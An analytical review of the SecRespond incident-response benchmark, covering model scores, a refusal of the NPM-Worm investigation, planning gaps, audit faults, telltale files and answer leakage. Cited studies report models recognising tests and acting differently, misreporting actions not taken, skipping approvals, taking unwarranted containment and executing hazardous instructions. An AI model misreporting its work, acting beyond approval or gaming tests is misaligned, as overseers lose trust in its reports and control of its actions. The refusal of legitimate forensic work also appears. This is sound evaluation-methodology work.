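No model fully solved any range, but some of the missing points may be unreachable. SSH-Miner has one of the simplest attacks, yet its best detection score is the lowest of any range. Almost every model missed the same three checkpoints there: the comprehensive persistence search, the evidence of password guessing and the puzzling Hydra residue. Excluding them would raise Claude Opus 4.7's detection score from 77.8% to 88.3%.

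Wang and colleagues find that scores fall as attack chains become longer and broader. Shiro-Fastjson and NPM-Worm fit this pattern, but RDP-Service-Abuse has the lowest average detection score despite having the fewest checkpoints. Nearly every model in that scenario missed how the intruder got in, through a guessed remote-desktop password and a service with weak permissions. The alerts cover only later steps, and the login history is in Windows event logs that are awkward to read on Linux. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed replacing the weak password, so the other models' plans would have left the account open to the same attack.

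ASP.NET-ViewState has by far the lowest planning scores. Models often found the malicious database trigger and the setting that let the database run system commands, but almost never planned to remove either.

Small score differences between models mean little. Every published checkpoint score in SSH-Miner and Redis-RCE is a multiple of one third, which is what three judges scoring a single run would produce. Wang and colleagues don't say how many times each model attempted a range. If each model made only one attempt, a lead of one or two points could easily disappear on a second.

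### Counting a refusal

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall scores, 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for planning, but these exclude NPM-Worm, which it refused. On the other nine ranges, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.9% and 57.6%, so Opus 4.7 still led by 1.1 percentage points in detection and 8.1 in planning.

If the refusal counted as zero, Claude Opus 4.7 would average about 71% and 59% and drop to eighth place in detection. The nine-range average estimates how well the model investigates when it agrees to, while the lower averages are closer to what a company would get if it relied on the model for every incident. A benchmark should report both, along with the number of refusals.

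Another option is to allow a limited number of retries after refusals, as Cisco Talos' *choose your fighter* did in its test of models examining security logs. Retries give a fuller picture of a model's skill, but the results should still include the refusals because a responder would lose time to them.

A refusal can also depend on how the task is presented. Claude Opus 4.7 refused to investigate the worm but, as one of the three judges, seems to have graded other models' reports on it. A builder could run the same prompt with a harmless disk to check whether a refusal comes from the prompt or from the malicious files.

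### Scores by skill

The next table averages the 23 models' scores in each dimension. It also includes the commercial scanner that examined the same disks.

| Dimension | Agents, detection | Agents, planning | Scanner, detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion entities | 75.4% | 46.7% | 43.6% |
| Persistence mechanisms | 58.8% | 36.7% | 2.1% |
| Baseline risks | 69.1% | 55.3% | 20.7% |
| Vulnerability risks | 63.3% | 50.7% | 50.0% |
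| Investigation and response quality | 59.9% | 31.8% | Not scored |

Persistence mechanisms were the hardest to detect, but even the weakest agent scored 38.4% on them, far more than the scanner did. The scanner matches files and settings against fixed lists. An extra line in a login file matches no known malware and breaks no standard rule, so someone has to read it and ask why it is there.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the scanner, which loses attribution points because it only lists isolated findings and doesn't explain how the intruder got in. It still outscored four of the 23 models on vulnerabilities, where version lists are most useful. A responder could sensibly use both, with the scanner checking software versions and the agent investigating what the intruder changed.

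### Why planning scores are lower

All 23 models scored higher on detection than on planning, with averages of 67.5% and 47.2%. Planning scores were higher in only six of the 229 combinations of model and range. The gap was widest for GPT-5.5, at 34.7 points, and narrowest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 8.5. Under the judges' instructions, 70% separates a strong score from a weak one, so nine models were strong at detection and none at planning.

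Wang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to incomplete repairs. The agents usually proposed the obvious first step, such as stopping the miner, but failed to replace stolen passwords, block the outgoing connection or confirm that the business service still worked. If they are right, current agents are better at finding problems than at completing repairs.

The gap may reflect more than this. An agent can't plan a repair for something it hasn't found, so missed artifacts lower both scores. The scales also differ. Half of the planning points depend on completeness, but the prompt for the Linux ranges has no instruction to cover verification steps, edge cases or side effects. An agent that gave the right repair for every problem and nothing else would score 50%.

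Looking only at problems that every model found removes the effect of missed artifacts. In SSH-Miner, all 23 models earned full detection marks on the four checkpoints below.

| Problem | Detection, out of 3 | Average planning, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious scheduled task | 3.00 | 1.07 |
| Malicious system service | 3.00 | 1.28 |
| Root login over SSH | 3.00 | 1.33 |
| Password login over SSH | 3.00 | 1.58 |

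The gap remains, so missed artifacts can't fully explain it. For root login, every model earned at least one of the two planning points, and 11 earned exactly one, as you would expect if those models proposed the right setting but didn't say how to test it.

GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.4 all earned full marks for finding the miner but averaged only 0.33 out of 2 for dealing with it, even though a correct instruction to stop it should have earned one point without any verification. The published scores don't show whether their plans were too vague, left out the step or broke the rule on dangerous advice.

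### What written procedures changed

Wang and colleagues also gave some models written procedures from an incident-response team, formatted as a "skill" that agents can load. The procedures describe how experts usually investigate a host and organise repairs, and include templates for the reports and the plan. Wang and colleagues left out everything specific to the ranges, such as malicious file paths, expected findings and checklist items.

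With the procedures, GPT-5.4's planning score on SSH-Miner rose from 26% to 83%, matching the best score any model achieved there without them. Its score on Docker-Escape rose by 43 points. GPT-5.4 Pro gained 52 points on SSH-Miner and 45 on Jenkins-RCE. The models themselves didn't change, so much of their original shortfall can't have come from an inability to write a good plan.

The procedures may have worked partly by revealing what the judges were scoring. A plan template with a space for verification would show that verification is required, which the Linux prompt doesn't mention. But the release doesn't include the procedures, so outsiders can't compare the template with the scoring rules.

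Unstated expectations can't fully explain the gains, because detection improved too. Claude Opus 4.7's detection of persistence mechanisms rose from 68% to 88%, and its planning for them rose from 49% to 75%. The procedures probably made that agent look in more places. But with the procedures, GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 12 points on Shiro-Fastjson and 11 on Docker-Escape. Wang and colleagues suggest that it stopped looking once it had covered the categories in the procedures.

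They conclude that procedures can correct many failures, especially in planning, but not all of them, and that agents need to learn from the outcomes of their own investigations. Responders usually work from their employer's procedures and templates, and a new employee without them might leave out the same steps as the agents. The original prompt may therefore not be a fair test, although someone could argue that a competent responder verifies a repair without being told to.

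The builder could separate these explanations by running each model with the original prompt, with one added sentence asking for verification and side effects, and with the full procedures. If the added sentence closed most of the planning gap, the gap would mainly reflect an unstated requirement. If only the full procedures helped, the models probably lacked a method. Publishing correctness and completeness separately would also help and would require no new runs, because the judges already record both.

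### Plans that nobody carries out

The judges grade every plan as text. They can recognise a missing step or a command that looks dangerous, but they could miss a mistyped name that would keep the application from restarting. A validated reference repair doesn't solve this, because an agent's plan may differ from it.

Other benchmarks run at least part of what a model writes. In Sec-ACE, models also repair known software flaws. Antipov reports that, where suitable tests exist, the researchers check that the program still works and that the patch stops the known attack. In Elastic Security Labs' *Evaluating LLMs for SOC automation*, researchers stage an intrusion in a live system and run the automated workflows that models write. They also record every tool call, so they can tell when a model reports the result of a check it never made. SecRespond's judges see only the finished reports, so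 they could give credit for such a claim.

Written plans also can't show whether an agent would act too readily. Every SecRespond host is compromised, so some containment is always justified. *Frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026), by OpenSec's developer, reports that eight models took unwarranted containment action in 45–97.5% of episodes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 92.5%, although its written plans in SecRespond had the fourth-highest score.

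## Expert audits and signs that the host is a test

SecRespond relies on experts to judge whether an intruder would have a reason to take each step and whether the finished disk looks like a company's server. Automated checks can't settle those questions, though they can confirm that a file exists, a service starts or an attack reaches its target. Wang and colleagues describe the expert reviews in a single sentence and don't list the questions the experts asked, but the published ranges suggest some that reviewers should ask.

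### Four reviews and the faults they should catch

In the blueprint review, experts check whether the attack chain is plausible and whether the range covers the intended skills. An auditor should ask what the intruder gains from each step and whether an earlier step already provided it. In NPM-Worm, for example, the intruder uses a leaked cloud key to deploy a miner, apparently on the same host where the worm can already run programs. The key may give more control than the worm has, but the published description doesn't include a reason for using it. An automated check would pass this step if the miner started.

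The auditor should also ask whether each checkpoint counts towards the right skill. In Redis-RCE, the intruder adds a login key to the root account, and the 23 models averaged 2.93 out of 3 for finding it. SecRespond's persistence mechanisms category has a skill for this kind of tampering, but the checkpoint counts towards "residual data file" instead. The persistence score therefore omits one of the backdoors that models found most reliably. A program that only checked that every checkpoint had a skill would miss this.

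The script review covers code quality and whether the attack is authentic. An auditor should ask whether the intruder had enough access to make each change, and whether the change would work on the host's operating system. Wang and colleagues label the Log4j-RCE range as CentOS 8, but its file listing puts root's scheduled jobs in `/var/spool/cron/crontabs/` and the login records in `/var/log/auth.log`, the usual locations on Ubuntu and Debian. CentOS normally keeps scheduled jobs in `/var/spool/cron/`, as the other two CentOS ranges do, and login records in `/var/log/secure`. The label may be wrong. If it is right, an ordinary CentOS system would never run the intruder's scheduled job, but a check that looked only for the job's file would still pass.

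In the alert review, experts confirm that coverage "meets the standard", which presumably refers to the rule that 30–40% of attack actions can trigger alerts. An auditor should also check that each alert's time, program and address match the disk, and that its text doesn't reveal anything else. For example, if the alert for the web shop's scheduled task includes the full command, and the command contains the path of the altered login file, then that file is no longer a silent artifact, even though the share of actions with an alert hasn't changed.

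The last review should check that the finished range is complete, with an auditor working through everything exactly as the agent receives it. The published Windows prompt includes an instruction not to recommend blocking "this IP", an address that belongs to the evaluation platform, but the prompt doesn't give the address. Wang and colleagues may have removed it before publication. If it was also missing during the tests, no agent could have known which address was meant, and checking only that the prompt file existed would not have revealed the problem.

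Auditors can score such judgements on a scale. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), which tests how command-line agents cope with unexpected changes to their environment, scores each change from 1 to 5 for plausibility (whether it could happen in practice) and for fidelity (how faithfully the test reproduces it). A 2 for plausibility means "technically possible but contrived", and a 2 for fidelity means a crude substitute with major artificial traces. Separate scores help with cases like the scheduled job in Log4j-RCE, which would score well for plausibility because intruders often use scheduled jobs, but badly for fidelity because it never runs.

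Wang and colleagues don't report how many auditors took part, whether the auditors had also built the ranges, or how many blueprints or scripts they rejected. They publish agreement figures for the judges that grade the agents, but not for the auditors. They also report no blind comparison in which experts try to tell a built host from one that a real intruder had broken into. Without this information, readers can't tell whether the audits were strict or just a formality. The number of rejections would be especially useful because it would show whether the reviews caught faults that the builders had missed.

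### What an audit of 150 ranges can show

RangeFactory accepts a range only after an agent has completed the whole attack, but a published audit still found faults in some accepted ranges. Jiang and colleagues randomly chose 150 of the 1,148 accepted ranges for independent checks. In 146 of them, the vulnerability still had its original effect. In 142, the recorded requirements and results of each attack matched what the auditors observed. Some ranges may have failed both checks, so between 8 and 12 of the 150 had at least one fault.

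The sample gives only an estimate of the rate among all accepted ranges. To show the uncertainty, Jiang and colleagues calculate a Wilson interval, a standard method that works well for proportions close to 100%. For the 146 ranges, n = 150, p = 146/150 = 0.9733, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

- Centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n) = (0.9733 + 0.0128) ÷ 1.0256 = 0.9615
- Half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n) = 1.96 × 0.0147 ÷ 1.0256 = 0.0281

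The interval therefore runs from about 93% to 99%. The full collection would then contain between 12 and 76 ranges whose vulnerability no longer behaves as it originally did. The interval for the 142 matching annotations runs from about 90% to 97%.

The real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger because each attack chain appears in four networks. A random sample of 150 ranges would contain only about 123 different chains, and one faulty chain could count several times. Jiang and colleagues allow for this grouping when they compare attacking models, but not in the audit. The auditors also did not assess realism, and a vulnerability can behave correctly in a network that no company would build.

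SecRespond has only ten ranges, so experts could audit them all, with no sampling error. But even if they found no faults, the experts would learn little about the next range from the same pipeline. If 26% of the pipeline's ranges had a fault, the chance of getting ten faultless ranges in a row would be 0.74 to the power of 10, or about 5%. After ten faultless ranges, the 95% upper confidence limit on the fault rate would therefore be about 26%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 faultless ranges in a row.

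Auditing SecRespond's 280 checkpoints would provide a larger sample, but the checkpoints are not all independent. Those in the same range share a host, a script and a snapshot, so one mistake can spoil several of them.

### Signs of construction on the disks

Other faults leave the range working but reveal that it is artificial. The file listings that Wang and colleagues published contain several names that could suggest this to an agent.

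| File | Range | What an agent could infer |
|---|---|---|
| `VulnWebApp.java` | Log4j-RCE | Someone made the application vulnerable on purpose |
| `.privesc_proof` and `.escalation_log` | Log4j-RCE, Next.js-RCE | The intruder gained root access, and someone recorded it |
| `plant-trigger.sql` | ASP.NET-ViewState | The database contains a malicious trigger |
| `schtasks-fired.log`, `wmi-fired.log` and `mssql-trigger-fired.log` | ASP.NET-ViewState | The intruder used a scheduled task, a WMI trigger and a database trigger |

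These are inferences from the names alone, and some of the files could be output from the intruder's own tools. Wang and colleagues don't report whether any agent used them as clues.

The results on ASP.NET-ViewState are mixed on whether the telltale files helped models. Models often found the database trigger, which had two such files but no alert. They almost always missed a malicious program library placed beside the text editor Notepad++, and that library had neither a telltale file nor an alert. But the scheduled task also had a telltale file, and models only occasionally recovered its hidden commands. In Log4j-RCE, only a few models fully identified the unsafe setting in the application's source code, despite the file's revealing name.

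Similar file names also recur across the ranges. In six of the eight Linux ranges, the listing shows a hidden program file beside a hidden log of the same name, such as `.xorg` and `.xorg.log`. Shiro-Fastjson and Log4j-RCE both have a login script called `java-env.sh`, and Next.js-RCE and NPM-Worm both have one called `node-env.sh`. Ten unrelated intruders probably wouldn't reuse names like this, though a single intruder might. An agent tuned on a few of the ranges could learn these patterns and score higher on the others without getting better at investigation in general.

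Some signs that a host is a test are outside its disk. In the Windows prompt, Wang and colleagues warn the agent that login keys with the comment `BENCHMARK-CONTROL-DO-NOT-REMOVE` belong to the "evaluation platform". The warning is sensible because an agent could otherwise blame the builders' logins on the intruder. But it also directly reveals that the host is part of a test, and it means the agent doesn't have to separate legitimate administration from the attack itself.

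The folder names may reveal even more. By default, the script described on Wang and colleagues' dataset card gives the agent a path that contains the range's name, such as `docker-escape` or `npm-worm`, so the agent could learn the type of attack before opening any files. The alerts are in a folder called `sas-mock`. The checklist is in the folder directly above the disk, so an agent with a command line could read the answers unless the user's setup blocks access to that folder. The published results may have come from a stricter setup, but anyone who repeats the test should copy the disk and alerts to folders with neutral names and keep the checklist on another machine.

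### Whether models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses Needham and colleagues' 2025 classification of the cues for this recognition. They include a rigid format, such as a multiple-choice question, and memory, when the model recognises a benchmark from its training data.

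*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models raised the possibility of a test during simulated work at an AI company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. For an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%.

Models may also notice that a host is a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of six models could partly separate test prompts from prompts in ordinary use. At the best layer of each model, the classifiers scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that the models represent some difference between the two kinds of prompt, but not that the difference affects their behavior.

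Souly and colleagues draw a useful distinction for range builders between suspicion caused by the task and suspicion caused by the environment. A company might well ask an agent to investigate a hacked server, so a model that finds the request itself suspicious would also find it suspicious in real use. A file called `plant-trigger.sql` would cause suspicion only in the test.

To separate the two causes, Souly and colleagues took coding tasks from their institute's real use of an AI agent and ran the same tasks in a simulator. They showed models a real session and a simulated one and asked which was the test. The best model was right only 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. But when the simulated sessions contained opportunities to sabotage safety research, all the models tested this way judged them more test-like than the real ones, so a convincing environment didn't make up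 for an unusual task.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with newer models. The researchers measured how often a model judged a simulated session more realistic than a real one, so 50% would mean the model couldn't tell them apart. The initial rates were 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5. The researchers then had the tested model criticise each step of the simulation and used its comments to write more realistic versions. This raised the rates to 26%, 7% and 6%, but most simulated sessions were still recognisable.

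### Whether awareness changes behaviour

In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test of models that control robots, models showed signs of suspecting a test in 19% of single-turn episodes with hazardous tasks and 6% of longer episodes in which the model acted repeatedly. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for most of these signs, behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The two other open-weight models showed the same pattern. But in one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test where the correct answer might be to refuse, then carried out the hazardous instruction anyway.

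The difference between 24% and 39% doesn't prove that awareness made the model safer, because some hazards may be so obvious that they make a model both suspicious and careful. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) has the same limitation. In its 1,680 runs, clear signs of awareness usually came with a refusal or a safe result, but the test could not show what would have happened without the suspicion.

Measuring awareness is also difficult. In *Instrumental Choices*, a broad keyword search mostly found ordinary uses of words such as "evaluator" and "simulation". *Propensity Inference* (2026) used GPT-5 to look for awareness, but human reviewers judged all its positive findings for models other than Claude to be false or ambiguous. Incident reports would cause the same problem, because responders routinely write about tests and simulated attacks.

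Greater realism can also change different models' behaviour in different directions. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' more realistic sessions, Claude Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it had not taken and skipped required approvals, while GPT-5.5 showed less concerning behaviour overall. The researchers attribute much of this to the scenarios, which had become longer and more gradual and no longer contained the blunt provocations that had led GPT-5.5 to take drastic action. These results can't isolate the effect of awareness of being tested.

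None of these studies tested incident response, so the effect on SecRespond's scores is unknown. A model that suspects a test might search harder because tests usually contain hidden answers, which would make it look better than it is in ordinary work. It might also write a more cautious plan or put in less effort. A builder could measure the overall effect by giving the same agents two versions of a disk, one with the telltale names and one without. To separate the effect of knowing about the test from the effect of hints about the attack, the builder could add a third version with a file that reveals the test but contains no information about the attack.

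### Checklists in training data

Wang and colleagues published every checklist in Chinese and English, together with the prompts and scoring instructions. This lets other researchers check the scoring, but it puts the answers online as plain text. The evidence is on disks stored as large compressed archives, so a company collecting web pages to train a model is more likely to pick up the answers than the evidence.

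This problem probably doesn't affect the results for the 23 models, because Wang and colleagues tested them before the release. Later models could have been trained on text that describes the extra line in root's login file on SSH-Miner. Only eight of the 23 models found that line, so a later model that had memorised it would wrongly seem to have overcome a known weakness. A model that recognised the benchmark could also infer that it was being tested.

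A builder can test for memorisation by rerunning the attack with different details. In SSH-Miner, for example, the builder could rename the service and put the extra line in a different startup file. An agent that investigates the disk should do about as well as before. If an agent instead reports the original `system-update-helper` service, which no longer exists, it has almost certainly remembered the published answer. A lower score alone would be weaker evidence, because the new hiding place might be harder to find.

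### Remedies and their costs

The most direct test of realism is to mix real and built hosts and ask experts to tell them apart. In another field, *AEGIS* (2026), a benchmark of AI-generated images in scientific papers, asked five experts to rate 200 images without telling them which came from real misconduct cases. The synthetic images averaged 4.21 out of 5 for visual realism, and those from real cases averaged 3.86. Experts can evidently find fakes more realistic than real examples, so a range builder should ask auditors to identify the built host as well as rate its realism.

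Each built host should be paired with a real one that has similar software and a similar breach, or auditors may tell them apart by those differences instead of by signs that one was built. Passwords and personal data should be replaced in the same way on both disks, since placeholders on only one would identify it. Even then, a test with ten pairs is weak. An auditor who guessed would have about a 1% chance of getting nine or more right, so nine would be good evidence that the built hosts are recognisable. But an auditor who could identify the built host 70% of the time would get nine or more right in only about 15% of tests. A score of seven or eight would be inconclusive.

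Real hosts are also hard to obtain. Scanlon and colleagues point out that privacy law limits the use of second-hand disks, especially when researchers want to share them. The 372 compromised hosts that informed SecRespond's choice of scenarios would be natural candidates, but their owners would have to agree, and Wang and colleagues don't say whether they have the disks. The comparison is still worth making because carefully staged disks can be unrealistic. *Creating and understanding email communication networks to aid digital forensic investigations* (2018) used practice drives that a team at the US Naval Postgraduate School had staged with considerable effort, and found that the drives lacked the complexity of disks from users outside universities.

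Removing the builder's files takes less work, but deleting them from the finished disk can cause new problems. The deletion changes the folder's modification time, and a checkpoint may depend on the file. The name `VulnWebApp` may also appear in logs and alerts, so renaming one file could make it inconsistent with them. Choosing ordinary names in the blueprint and running the attack again is safer, although the builder then has to collect new alerts, take a new snapshot and recheck the checklist. The control keys could have names that a company's own management system would use, with a short inventory of approved keys for the agent to consult, so that the agent has to check the keys as a human responder does.

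A builder can also keep some ranges private. Jiang and colleagues plan to release exploit instructions and complete recordings only under controlled, research-only terms, and they keep the hidden objectives out of the evaluation files. The builder of a response range would need to protect both the disk and the checklist. But outsiders can't find mistakes in a private range the way they can notice the odd file locations in Log4j-RCE, whose listing is public. Even a private range isn't fully secret, because testing a model through its developer's online service sends parts of the disk to that developer. One compromise is to publish a few complete ranges as examples and let outside auditors inspect the rest under a confidentiality agreement.

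Finally, builders can replace ranges regularly, which also helps when models become too good for a fixed test. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite Claude Opus 4.6's 93% success rate on Cybench, a fixed set of hacking challenges, as a sign that models are nearing the maximum score on such tests. The easiest way to renew a range is to change names, addresses and hiding places, but an agent could still remember the overall attack. A completely new range needs its own host, attack, checklist and expert reviews. Scores from different editions are also hard to compare, because a higher score may only mean that the new ranges are easier. To check this, the builder can keep two or three private ranges in consecutive editions and run old and new models on both editions.
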